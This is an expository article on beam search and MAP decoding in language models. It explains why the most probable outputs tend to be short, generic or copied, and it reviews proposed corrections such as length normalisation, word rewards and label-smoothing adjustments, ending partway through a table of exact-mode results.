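# Beam search bias: how decoding for the most probable output departs from the training data

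## What beam search computes

Beam search is an algorithm for producing text from a language model. It uses the model's word probabilities to look for the output that is most probable as a whole. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) traces the method to Lowerre's 1976 work and describes it as the most widely used way of generating output in neural machine translation.

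Beam search output differs systematically from the model's training data. It is often shorter, blander or more repetitive. Some of this bias comes from searching for the most probable output, which can be quite unlike the model's ordinary outputs. Some arises because the search is approximate and examines only a tiny part of what the model could write.

### Sequence probabilities

A language model treats text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands of entries. Given an input x (a sentence to translate, say) and the tokens written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. These probabilities add up to 1. The chain rule of probability turns them into a probability for a whole output of T tokens:

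P(y₁, …, y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

In practice, software adds the logarithms of these factors because the product of several hundred small numbers is too small for a computer to store reliably. A log-probability is zero or negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the output.

The model's vocabulary includes a special end-of-sequence token. The model gives this token a probability at every position, as it does every other token, and an output is complete once the end-of-sequence token appears. This lets outputs of different lengths share one probability distribution. Aboulalaâ (2026) adds in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the probabilities of all finite outputs sum to 1 only if generation is certain to stop eventually.

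Training sets the model's parameters to make the training text as probable as possible, a criterion called maximum likelihood. By the chain rule, the log-probability of a text is a sum over its positions, so training amounts to raising the probability of the token that came next at each position. Aboulalaâ explains that the frequencies in the training text are not enough on their own, because they give probability zero to any text outside it. Maximum likelihood applies to the distribution as a whole and has no term for which output should be most probable, so choosing one output from the distribution is a separate decision.

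A very small model shows how much depends on that decision. Suppose that, for some input, the first token is A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.4, and the end-of-sequence token with probability 0.1. After A, five tokens are equally likely. After B, token C has probability 0.9 and token D has the remaining 0.1. Every two-token output then ends. The model can write eight different outputs:

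| Output | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A plus one of five tokens (five outputs) | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 each |
| BC | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
| BD | 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Empty output | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The mode is a model's most probable output for a given input. Here the mode is BC, even though A is the more probable first token. The outputs that begin with A have a total probability of 0.5, but it is divided among five outputs.

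Researchers usually call the search for the mode maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, point out that the name comes from classifiers that use Bayes' rule, which start from a prior belief about how likely each answer is and update it using the input. A neural translation model has no prior over outputs and computes P(y | x) directly, so nothing in it is a posterior in the Bayesian sense. Eikema and Aziz keep the term because it is standard in their field.

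### Greedy decoding and beam search

A real model has too many possible outputs for a decoder to list them all and pick the most probable, so decoders use approximate search. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) observe in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are already more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at every step until that token is the end-of-sequence token. In the example, it takes A (0.5), then one of the five tied tokens (0.2), and stops with an output of probability 0.10. That is less than a third of the probability of BC and no more than that of the empty output. Stahlberg (2019) calls this the garden-path problem in the survey *Neural Machine Translation*. The early choice looks good but has weak continuations, and greedy decoding cannot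 undo it.

Beam search reduces the risk by keeping several partial outputs at each step. The number it keeps, k, is the beam width, and greedy decoding is beam search with a width of 1. The standard procedure is as follows.

1. Start with one empty partial output, whose log-probability is 0.
2. Extend each partial output in the beam by every token in the vocabulary, adding the log-probability of the new token to the running total. Leave outputs that have already ended as they are.
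3. Keep the k candidates with the highest totals and discard the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the stopping rule applies, then return the most probable finished output.

With a width of 5 and a vocabulary of 32,000, beam search ranks up to 160,000 candidates at each step and keeps five. In the example, a search of width 2 keeps A (0.5) and B (0.4) at the first step and drops the empty output (0.1). At the second step it compares the five A outputs, at 0.10 each, with BC at 0.36 and BD at 0.04, and keeps BC and one of the A outputs. Both then end, and the search returns BC, which is the mode.

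A wider beam does not guarantee a more probable output, as Stahlberg notes. Suppose we change the example so that C and D each have probability 0.5 after B, and each is followed by one of ten equally likely tokens before the output ends. At the second step BC and BD have probability 0.20 each, so they fill both places in the beam and push out every output that starts with A. At the third step they split into outputs of probability 0.02, and beam search returns one of these. Greedy decoding, which stayed with A, still returns an output of probability 0.10.

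Stahlberg and Byrne stop the search as soon as the most probable output in the beam has ended. Each further token multiplies the probability of a partial output by a number no greater than 1, so the unfinished outputs in the beam, which are already less probable than the finished one, can never become more probable than it. The finished output may still not be the mode, because the search may have discarded the mode several steps earlier.

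Working software often uses a different stopping rule. *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the code of two popular libraries, Hugging Face Transformers and fairseq, follows a "first come, first served" rule. The code moves each finished output out of the beam into a separate store, fills the beam with unfinished ones, and stops when the store holds k outputs. Many research papers instead assume that finished outputs stay in the beam, where better candidates can still displace them, and that the search ends only when every output in the beam has ended. In the original example at width 3, the empty output survives the first step under either version. In the version papers assume, it must then compete with the A outputs to stay in the beam, whereas the library code stores it where they cannot displace it.

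The two versions scored about the same on translation but differed on summarisation. Kasai and colleagues measured overlap with human-written summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The library version scored 30.3, the version in the papers 28.0, and greedy decoding 30.7. The beam width alone therefore does not determine how a system decodes. They also proposed a "patience factor" that multiplies the number of finished outputs needed before the search stops. Waiting longer helped translation, while stopping sooner helped summarisation.

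The finished outputs at the end of a search form the candidate list, or n-best list. Hugging Face's library guide, *Text generation strategies*, documents separate settings for the number of beams and the number of candidates to return. By default, the library uses greedy decoding, which produces only one output. In the worked example, a width of 2 yields a list of BC and one A output. Their combined probability is 0.46, so more than half of the model's probability is on outputs outside the list.

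### Ancestral sampling

A program can also draw from the distribution by ancestral sampling. It draws each token at random according to the model's unaltered next-token probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws the end-of-sequence token. The method is called ancestral because it draws each token after its "ancestors", the tokens that come before it in the chain rule.

To draw the first token in the example, a sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of length 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for the end, then picks a uniformly random number. A value of 0.73 falls in the piece for B. The second draw uses pieces of 0.9 for C and 0.1 for D, and a value of 0.31 gives C. The chance of drawing BC this way is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which is the probability the chain rule gives it. The same holds for every output, so drawing one token at a time gives an unbiased sample from the distribution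 over whole sequences. Picking the most probable token at each step, however, can miss the most probable sequence, as the greedy decoding example showed.

In a thousand samples from this model, about 500 would begin with A, 360 would be BC, 100 would be empty and 40 would be BD. The mode is BC, so anyone who judged the model by its mode alone would conclude that it always starts with B, when it does so only 40% of the time. In longer outputs the mode usually has a much smaller share of the probability than it does here. If the most probable token had probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, the sequence of those tokens would turn up about once in 2,900 samples.

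Eikema and Aziz use samples to find out what a model has learned. They do not recommend giving a user a single sample as the answer, and they do not expect a single sample to beat the output of beam search.

### Two kinds of error, two measures

A search error occurs when the decoder fails to find the mode. A model error occurs when the model gives a worse output a higher probability than a better one. In the worked example, greedy decoding makes a search error whatever the tokens mean. If BC is a bad translation and the A outputs are good ones, there is also a model error, and the search error hides it because greedy decoding returns a good translation while the more accurate search returns a bad one. Counting search errors with certainty requires knowing the mode, so Stahlberg and Byrne built an exact search for their study.

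Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that a model assigns to a text, so a low value means the model predicted the text well. BLEU scores a machine translation by how many of its word sequences, usually up to four words long, also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for translations that are too short.

### Where beam search is in use in 2026

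Machine translation is still the main use of beam search. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, treat beam search as common practice in the field and 5 as the usual width. They ran it on NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, and on Tower+, a large language model further trained for translation. With NLLB-200, the best width varied a good deal across target languages, which suggests that a single default serves some languages poorly. *Ladders in Chaos* (2026) studies an alternative, best-of-N sampling, which draws many translations from a large language model and uses a separate selector to choose one.

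Speech recognition uses beam search to turn audio into the most probable transcript. *A Systematic Comparison of Search Space Complexity and Efficiency* (Berger, Kleppel and Schlüter, 2026) notes that many recent papers report only a small fixed width of 1 to 8, and its experiments suggest that this is too little. For one recogniser combined with a language model, the share of wrong words fell from 10.4% at width 1 to 4.8% when the search could hold up to 256 partial transcripts and dropped those scoring far below the best. This search held five or fewer half the time, but 242 or more in the most uncertain 1% of moments. Engineers at NVIDIA also build beam search into tools for live transcription. *TurboBias 2.0* (Bataev, Grigoryan and colleagues, 2026) tests their system, which recognises names and technical terms, with greedy decoding and with a beam of 32.

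More recently, beam search has been used for reasoning, where the units in the beam are often whole steps of an argument. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes a version in which a language model proposes n next steps for each of k partial solutions, a verifier scores the nk candidates, and the search keeps the best k. Because the score is no longer the model's own probability, the search no longer aims at the mode. Other versions stay closer to the original by ranking steps by perplexity. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) examines these alongside searches that use a trained scorer.

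He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, analyse a search that prunes by estimated log-probability and uses a separate reward model only to choose among the finished answers. Its advantage over best-of-N sampling is that it has to find only one right token at a time. If the right token has probability 0.5 at each of 20 steps, a sampled whole answer is right about once in a million draws. Their guarantee depends on the strong assumption that, at every length, the beginning of the right answer is more probable, by some margin, than any other beginning of the same length. If BC were the right answer in the worked example, it would fail this condition at its first token, because B has probability 0.4 and A has 0.5.

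Aboulalaâ reports that developers of chat and creative writing systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026, and that the deployed systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google default to a form of sampling that leaves out the least probable tokens. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Tokens* that beam search works well where the length of the output is fairly predictable, as in translation and summarisation, but is less suited to dialogue and stories. Most programming interfaces to language models still offer greedy decoding.

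## Why the most probable output is often too short

Length bias is the tendency of high-probability outputs to be shorter than the reference texts, which people wrote for the same inputs. It arises because an output's probability is, by the chain rule, the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so a long output has more factors below 1 than one that ends early. The empty output has only one factor, the probability of the end-of-sequence token in the first position.

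Suppose that a correct translation has 20 tokens, including the end-of-sequence token, and that the model gives each of them a probability of 0.5. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about 0.95 in a million. If the empty output has a probability of one in a million, it is more probable than the correct translation. Both numbers are reasonable, because a probability of 0.5 is right wherever two wordings are equally good, and ancestral sampling would produce the empty output only once in a million draws. The rest of the probability is spread over a huge number of other translations, each of which may be less probable than the empty one.

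Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, describe the probability of ending early as a budget that a longer translation must stay within to rank higher. In their example, the correct translation is "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing". The empty translation has a log-probability of −10.1, and the correct translation falls below that by the third step. Greedy decoding and narrow beams never compare the two, because the empty translation ranks 622nd among the candidates at the first step and is dropped. A beam wide enough to keep the empty translation will rank it above the correct one.

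Length bias therefore grows with the beam width. The outputs of Murray and Chiang's Russian–English system were 0.90 times as long as the references at width 10 and 0.31 times as long at width 1,000, where 37.3% of them were empty. (Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search, which a later section covers, found that the mode itself was empty for more than half of their test sentences.)

The arithmetic cannot fully explain why the most probable output is often too short, because a model that had learned to translate perfectly would give the empty output a probability of almost zero. Researchers have proposed several reasons why trained models give it a higher probability.

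### Training adjusts one position at a time

Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016) found this problem in a system that suggested chat replies. The suggestions stayed too short even after the system was trained on billions of examples. In *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, they attribute the problem to local normalisation, the requirement that the next-token probabilities add up to 1 at each position separately.

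They compare a correct reply of many tokens with a wrong reply of one token. The gap between the two log-probabilities, the global margin, is the sum of the local margin, which is the gap at the first position, and the log-probabilities of the correct reply's remaining tokens. The sum of those remaining log-probabilities is always negative and falls as the reply gets longer. Training widens the local margin, but the benefit shrinks quickly once the margin is positive, and regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small) then stops it from growing. If the correct first token has probability 0.8 and the wrong reply 0.2, the local margin is comfortably positive. But if all ten tokens of the correct reply have probability 0.8, the whole reply has probability 0.11, which is lower than the wrong reply's 0.2.

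Sountsov and Sarawagi tested this on artificial data in which the best long output had a true probability of 0.54, regardless of its length, and the one-token output had 0.40. Without regularisation, a chain-rule model learned the same gap as a model that gives each whole sequence a single score. As they strengthened the regularisation, the chain-rule model began to rank the short output first, although its local margin stayed positive. At a fixed moderate strength, it made this error whenever the long output had more than two tokens. Local normalisation caused the error in these tests only when fitting was limited, and they accept that with unlimited data and capacity the chain-rule model would represent all lengths faithfully.

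The effect accounts for a minority of errors on real conversations. Sountsov and Sarawagi looked at the wrong replies that a beam of width 15 chose for Reddit comments and film subtitles. In 27% of the Reddit cases and 21% of the subtitle cases, the correct reply was more probable at the first token where the two differed but less probable overall. In most of the remaining cases, it was already less probable at that token. Fewer than 2% of the errors were search errors, so a wider beam would have helped little. They proposed a model that scores whole replies against one another. It kept some accuracy on replies longer than eight tokens, where the chain-rule model had none, but it can only choose from a fixed list of replies.

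### The label-bias argument

Murray and Chiang trace the short outputs to label bias, a known weakness of models that produce their output while still reading the input. In their example, a system translates the French *un hélicoptère* word by word. After reading only *un*, it must divide the probability between "a" and "an". Suppose it gives "a" 0.6 and "an" 0.4. The next word could be "helicopter", "chopper" or "whirlybird" after "a", but only "autogyro" after "an". "An autogyro" keeps the full 0.4, while each of the others gets about 0.2. The probabilities of the continuations of any beginning must add up to 1, so reading *hélicoptère* cannot lower the probability already given to "an". Murray and Chiang regard a finished output as the extreme case. Its only continuation is nothing, so if a model overestimates the probability of ending, no later step can correct the error.

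Eikema and Aziz reply that label bias in this sense requires a partly hidden input, as in simultaneous translation. A standard translation model has the whole source sentence before it produces its first token, so the chain rule can represent any distribution over outputs, including one with the right lengths. Sountsov and Sarawagi make the same point, although they also blame local normalisation.

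Murray and Chiang had already granted that the model has access to the input. They argue that it can still misjudge the beginning of an output, especially when it has little training data. Their claim is therefore about estimation error, and their own test of it is inconclusive. When they widened the beam from 10 to 150 without any correction, BLEU fell by 2.4 points for a model trained on all their Russian–English data, by 3.6 points with half the data and by 1.9 points with a tenth. Eikema and Aziz's reply therefore rules out label bias as a limit on what the model can represent, but training may still produce poor estimates of when to stop.

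Eikema and Aziz also dispute that a short mode shows the model is faulty, because a model can have a short mode without underestimating the average length. In their translation models, ancestral samples matched the lengths of the references reasonably well, while beam search outputs were usually shorter.

Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, confirmed in a controlled experiment that beam search's length bias gets worse when more outputs are acceptable. They trained translation models on source sentences cut to between 0% and 100% of their length and left the target sentences whole, so a shorter source allowed more acceptable outputs. When they drew 1,000 samples per sentence, length bias was very slight at every setting. With beam search, the bias and its dependence on beam width both grew as the source got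 shorter. This is consistent with the fact that a model that spreads its probability over more outputs gives less to each long one. The result surprised Riley and Chiang because most reports of length bias came from translation, a fairly constrained task. One explanation they offer is that people rarely use beam search for open-ended writing, so the bias goes unnoticed there.

### Too much probability on ending early

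Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, removed every empty sentence from their training data. At a beam width of 512, about half of the translations between English and German were still empty, as were 1% to 3% of those for Chinese and Japanese. The end-of-sequence token never came first in training, so it should have been among the least probable first tokens. But in the German–English model, which was trained without the label smoothing described below, its log-probability as the first token was −8.94, compared with −27.50 for the least probable token in the vocabulary.

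One explanation for the short outputs is that they all end with the same end-of-sequence token. A model scores each token by comparing a vector for the current position with a fixed vector for that token. The end-of-sequence token's vector therefore has to score high at the end of every sentence and very low everywhere else. As a result, the model gives the token some probability at positions where no training sentence ended.

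Shi and colleagues tested the effect of sharing one end token across all sentence lengths by giving each length its own, so that a 12-word sentence ended with a different token from a 13-word one. In German–English, the log-probability of the empty output fell from −9.41 to −30.7, and the share of empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. Outputs were still only 0.74 times as long as the references. The shared token explains most of the empty outputs, but something else must be shortening the rest. Shi and colleagues tested 200 sentences per language pair and did not report translation quality.

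The training data also matters. For a given source length, target lengths vary more in English–German data than in Japanese–Chinese data. Shi and colleagues filtered the English–German data to keep only the more common target lengths for each source length. Empty outputs fell from 42.5% to 20% with a mild filter and to 1% with a strict one. Filtering may also remove truncated or mismatched translations, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of natural variety in length from that of noise.

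Given that ambiguity, a high probability of stopping early may not be a mistake. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) argues that it can be a sensible inference. Even after someone has filtered the empty outputs out of a dataset, few people would risk $1,000 to win $1 by betting that the test set has none, so they still think there is some chance of finding one. A model trained on text with stray end tokens in odd places may generalise in the same way. Even if the empty output has no probability, the most probable output could correctly be a single word followed by the end token.

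*Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* (Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho, 2021) measures how often a model makes stopping early more probable than finishing the reference translation. At each position, it compares the probability of an end token with that of the whole remainder of the reference. The oversmoothing rate is the share of positions where the end token is more probable. In the example with 20 tokens at 0.5 each, the end token's probability must be below one in a million at the first position to avoid this, but only below 3% when five tokens remain. No other token's probability has to vary over such a wide range. Well-trained translation models had oversmoothing rates between 34% and 56%.

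Kulikov and colleagues then trained the models further with a penalty for each position where stopping was more probable. The share of such positions fell to 3% for the best system and 17% for the worst. Perplexity on the reference translations hardly changed, so models can predict text equally well and still differ greatly in how readily they stop. With a strong penalty, outputs kept roughly the same length at every beam width. Translation quality improved at large widths but stayed below the quality at small widths, where the penalty did not help.

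### The label-smoothing bound

Label smoothing is a common training technique that stops a model from becoming overconfident. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct next token towards 1. Label smoothing instead sets a target of 1 − α for the correct token and spreads the remaining α, typically 0.1, evenly over the V tokens of the vocabulary.

Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, work out what this does to whole outputs. If q is the true probability of a token, a perfectly trained model gives it the probability

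p = (1 − α)q + α/V

Since q lies between 0 and 1, p is never below α/V and never above 1 − α + α/V. The empty output consists of one token, so its probability is at least α/V. An output of T tokens has a probability of at most (1 − α + α/V)ᵀ. The empty output must win whenever

(1 − α + α/V)ᵀ < α/V

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − α + α/V), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the longest output that can still compete:

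T_max = log(α/V) / log(1 − α + α/V)

With α = 0.1 and V = 32,000, this is −12.676 / −0.10536, or about 120.3. Any output of 121 tokens or more is less probable than the empty one, whatever the input. The bound assumes that the true probability of every token is 1. If the true probability were 0.8 on average, each factor would be about 0.72, and any output of 39 tokens or more would be less probable than the empty one.

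For probable tokens, α/V is negligible, so label smoothing amounts to a penalty of log(1 − α) per token, or −0.105 when α is 0.1. This closely matches what Shi and colleagues had measured two years earlier, when label smoothing lowered the average log-probability of a reference token by 0.10 to 0.11 in all four of their translation directions. For German–English, the average fell from −0.40 to −0.51. A 20-word translation therefore scored about −8.0 without smoothing, higher than the empty output at −8.94. With smoothing it scored about −10.2, lower than the empty output at −9.41. Smoothing had lowered the score of the empty output by 0.47 and that of the full translation by about 2.2.

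Liang and colleagues undo the effect at decoding time. Solving the equation above for q gives (p − α/V)/(1 − α). Real models sometimes give a token a probability below α/V, which would make q negative. The corrected rule therefore subtracts a threshold δ from every probability, sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The ranking of the tokens at each step stays the same, so greedy decoding does not change. For English–German at width 200, the correction with δ = α/V raised BLEU from 37.2 to 38.0, and a threshold a thousand times larger raised it to 39.3. At that larger threshold, the rule removes every token whose probability is below about 0.3%, which would include an early end token at the levels that Shi and colleagues measured.

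Label smoothing is only part of the cause. Liang and colleagues' models trained without it produced longer translations, but their English–German scores still fell from 40.3 at beam width 4 to 38.2 at width 200. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) reports that label smoothing usually increases how often the empty output is more probable than the beam search output. Riley and Chiang found that it had essentially no effect on the length of beam search outputs. Both findings can be true, because beam search can discard an empty output that is more probable than the output it returns.

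### Length normalisation and word rewards

Most systems leave the model alone and change the score that ranks the outputs. Let s be the log-probability of an output and m its number of tokens. Three corrections are common:

- **Length normalisation** uses s / m^β. With β = 1 the score is the average log-probability per token.
- **The penalty in Google's 2016 translation system** uses s / ((5 + m)/6)^β, which grows more slowly with length.
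- **A word reward** uses s + γm, which adds a constant γ for every token.

In the opening example, the correct translation has s = −13.86 with 20 tokens, and the empty output has s = −13.82 with one. The correct translation scores higher under all three corrections. Length normalisation with β = 1 gives it −0.69 against −13.82 for the empty output, Google's penalty gives −3.33 against −13.82, and a word reward of 0.2 gives −9.86 against −13.62.

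A word reward multiplies the probability of every token by e^γ. At γ = 0.69 that factor is about 2, so adding a token with a probability above 0.5 raises an output's score. The resulting scores no longer form a probability distribution, and the highest-scoring output may no longer be the most probable one.

Murray and Chiang choose γ by decoding about a thousand sentences and comparing lengths. If the outputs are shorter than the references on average, they raise γ. If the outputs are longer, they lower it, and then they decode again. For Russian–English, the results were as follows (length is relative to the references):

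| Beam width | BLEU (length), no correction | BLEU (length), word reward | BLEU (length), length normalisation | Tuned γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 (0.90) | 26.5 (0.98) | 26.2 (0.96) | 0.716 |
| 150 | 22.5 (0.81) | 26.5 (0.98) | 26.3 (0.97) | 0.617 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 (0.31) | 25.7 (1.02) | 25.3 (1.02) | 0.562 |

Both corrections recover nearly all of the loss. The best γ changes with the beam width because tuning corrects the length of the search's outputs, and those outputs differ between widths. Without a reward, a wider beam finds more of the short outputs that score highly. With a large reward, it can find more of the long ones, so a value that suits a narrow beam may make the outputs of a wide one too long. The direction of the change is hard to predict. Between widths 10 and 200, the best γ fell from 1.20 to 0.97 for French–English but rose from 0.353 to 0.475 for English–French,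 with the same data and architecture. At width 50, varying γ between 0 and 1.2 changed BLEU by more than 5 points for German–English.

Length normalisation with β = 1 needs no tuning. Murray and Chiang consider this a drawback, because the method changes the model's scores without any corresponding training. Sountsov and Sarawagi tried β = 0.5 and β = 1 on their chat replies and found that both values produced longer replies but reduced accuracy on short ones.

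### Length bias in large language models

The most probable output of a large language model can also be empty, as the next section describes, but chat systems rarely produce it because they mostly sample. Length bias appears instead when software uses a model's probabilities to rank candidates of different lengths. The usual correction for this bias toward shorter candidates often creates a bias toward longer ones.

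Classification shows this bias in a simple form. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B sort questions by topic, choosing the most probable label. It chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often. When they averaged each label's probability over its tokens, the model chose "Business & Finance" too often, because "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &" and raises the average. With five examples in the prompt, averaging raised the model's mean F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) over eight datasets only from 54.2 to 54.7. Also dividing each label's averaged probability by the one it gets when the input is blank or meaningless raised the score to 63.5, though this did worse than the raw probabilities on two datasets with few, simple labels.

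The same reversal occurs in running text. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, studied probabilities as a measure of how confident Llama 3.1 8B is in its answers. The probability of the whole output fell with length, while the average per token rose. For translation, quality scores showed almost no trend with length, so neither trend reflected a change in quality. The average probably rises because later tokens are easier to predict. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports that average log-probability increases by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth. To correct for this, Vashurin and colleagues fit a straight line to confidence against length and keep only the deviation from it. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge in training data reaches a model's answers, still uses the plain per-token average to reduce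 length bias when scoring candidate answers.

Some recommendation systems use a language model to write the title of the next product a customer might want, with a beam search that allows only titles in the catalogue. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *LBR* that these systems recommend too many products with short titles, and too many with long titles once length normalisation is on. Deep in a long title, the catalogue may allow only one or two next tokens, so their probabilities are close to 1 and raise the average. Instead of dividing by the token count, Li and colleagues divide by the sum of log₂ n over the steps of the title, where n is the number of tokens the catalogue allows at each step. A token that is the only option then adds nothing to the length, and a choice among eight adds 3.

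Average log-probability also influences which texts go into training, because developers who collect worked solutions from strong models often keep those to which the model in training gives the highest average. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, applied four such methods to 16,000 solutions to mathematics problems and found that all four favoured solutions with long reasoning steps. The first token of a step is hard to predict because the argument could go in many directions, and its low log-probability lowers the average less in a long step. One eight-token step began with a token at a log-probability of −6.69 and averaged −2.15, while a 67-token step that began at −5.48 averaged −0.41. Leaving the first token of every step out of the average improved the accuracy of models trained on the selected solutions by about 6%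 over the best earlier method of this kind.

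## Why the most probable output is often generic or copied

Correcting for length does not guarantee a good output. Suppose a translation system gives an exact copy of the source sentence a probability of one in a billion. A translation of 30 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each is already slightly less probable than the copy, and longer translations fall further behind. This happens because there is only one exact copy, while the probability of a good translation is divided among many wordings. Length normalisation hardly affects the comparison, since the copy is about as long as a translation. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) uses this case to show that the most probable output can have faults other than being too short.

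### How wordings share probability

Early neural chatbots tended to reply "I don't know" to almost any message. Suppose that, in the training conversations, 2% of replies to "What did you do at the weekend?" are "I don't know" and the other 98% are divided equally among 10,000 specific replies. Each specific reply has a probability of 0.0098%, so "I don't know" is about 200 times as probable as any one of them. Ancestral sampling would still give a specific reply 98% of the time.

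Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied how probability is divided among surface forms, the different strings that express one idea, in multiple-choice tests. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A language model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't an option, which leaves little for "Whirlpool bath". On a question about the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A."

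Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt such as "the answer is:". The ratio measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. If "I don't know" makes up 2% of replies to every message, its ratio is 1. A reply about hiking with a probability of 0.0098% after this message and 0.0001% after other messages has a ratio of 98. Researchers had already used this idea, a form of mutual information, to make chatbot replies more varied and appropriate. With the largest GPT-3 model, choosing answers by this ratio raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on one test of common sense and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a science test.

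To find out whether competition between wordings explained the gains, Holtzman and colleagues reversed some questions. They compared the probability of "the bar closed" after each cause, rather than the probability of each cause after "The bar closed because". The scored string is then the same for every cause, so wordings cannot compete. In the original direction, "it was 3:30 AM" was about 55 times less probable than "it was 3 AM", but in the reversed direction the two causes made "the bar closed" almost equally probable. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason why raw probability does badly. Their accuracy figures support this only weakly, because reversing the questions raised the accuracy of raw probability for four of the eight models, by 4 points at most, and lowered it for three, including the largest.

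*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson et al., 2023) shows when competition between wordings can change a model's answer. If a model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, all other strings share the remaining 0.10. Even if synonyms of "puddle" held all of that, the total would be 0.45, so the choice could not change. For models trained to follow instructions, listing the options in the prompt along with two solved examples left at most 5% of questions where competition could have affected the answer. Accuracy did not always improve, however, and it fell substantially for some models without instruction training. Listing the acceptable wordings in the prompt therefore removes most of the competition, but the model can still make other mistakes.

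Requests for a story or a conversation don't come with a list of possible answers. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that surface form competition may explain generic output when a model is uncertain, but they leave testing this to future work.

### A perfect model with a bad mode

Yoshida and colleagues argue that the most probable output can be bad even when the model has no error. They call the cause a low-entropy distractor, an undesired output with few variants. A distribution has low entropy when a few outputs hold most of its probability.

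Suppose an input has N good outputs, all equally probable, and that a fraction ε of the training examples has instead one of M bad outputs, also equally probable. A perfectly trained model gives each good output the probability (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/M. A bad output is the mode when

ε/M > (1 − ε)/N, which rearranges to ε > M/(M + N)

If a short sentence has 20 good translations and 10 bad outputs, the most probable output is a good translation as long as less than a third of the data is noise. With 1,000 good translations, that threshold falls to about 1%. A scientific abstract might involve a hundred independent choices between two wordings, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ good versions and a threshold of 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were noise, the most probable output of a perfect model of such abstracts would be bad, but only one in a trillion random samples from it would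 be.

Refusals can be distractors too. Yoshida's doctoral thesis, *Making the Most of your Model*, takes the request "Write a sonnet about NLP" and the reply "I can't." At one binary choice per word, a 100-word sonnet has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, so their average probability is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If developers train a chatbot towards the replies that human raters score highest, the probability of the refusal is at least the chance that the earlier model wrote it multiplied by the chance that a rater mistakenly gave it top marks. For that product to fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, at least one of the two chances would have to be below one in a quadrillion. The thesis also explains why real chatbots may avoid this problem. Of 20 sonnets that GPT-4 wrote for this request in July 2023, 18 began with "Upon", so the model was choosing among far fewer versions than the calculation assumes.

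The mode can also be dull when the data contain no noise. In another example from the thesis, each position in a four-word sentence has one common word, with probability 10%, and 90 rare words, with probability 1% each. About 66% of sentences contain only rare words, but the mode consists of the four common words, because that sentence has a probability of one in 10,000 and each sentence of rare words has a probability of one in 100 million. Such a plain sentence might suit a technical manual but not a novel.

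Other noise harms sampling but leaves the mode intact. If each word in a set of good 100-word stories has a 10% chance of being misspelt, a sampled story has ten mistakes on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 has none. (Yoshida and colleagues print this chance as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is wrong.) The mode has no mistakes, because the correct spelling of each word is at least nine times as probable as any misspelling. There are many possible misspellings, each improbable, so common sampling methods can reduce this noise by leaving out the least probable tokens. Yoshida and colleagues knew of no comparable protection against distractors for methods that look for the mode.

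### The exact modes of real models

Yoshida and colleagues then found the exact modes of five models, using a search method described in a later section. Two of them, Alpaca and Guanaco, are versions of LLaMA-7B trained further to follow instructions and chat.

| Model | Task | Inputs | Share with an empty mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese–English translation | 2,002 sentences | 57.7% |
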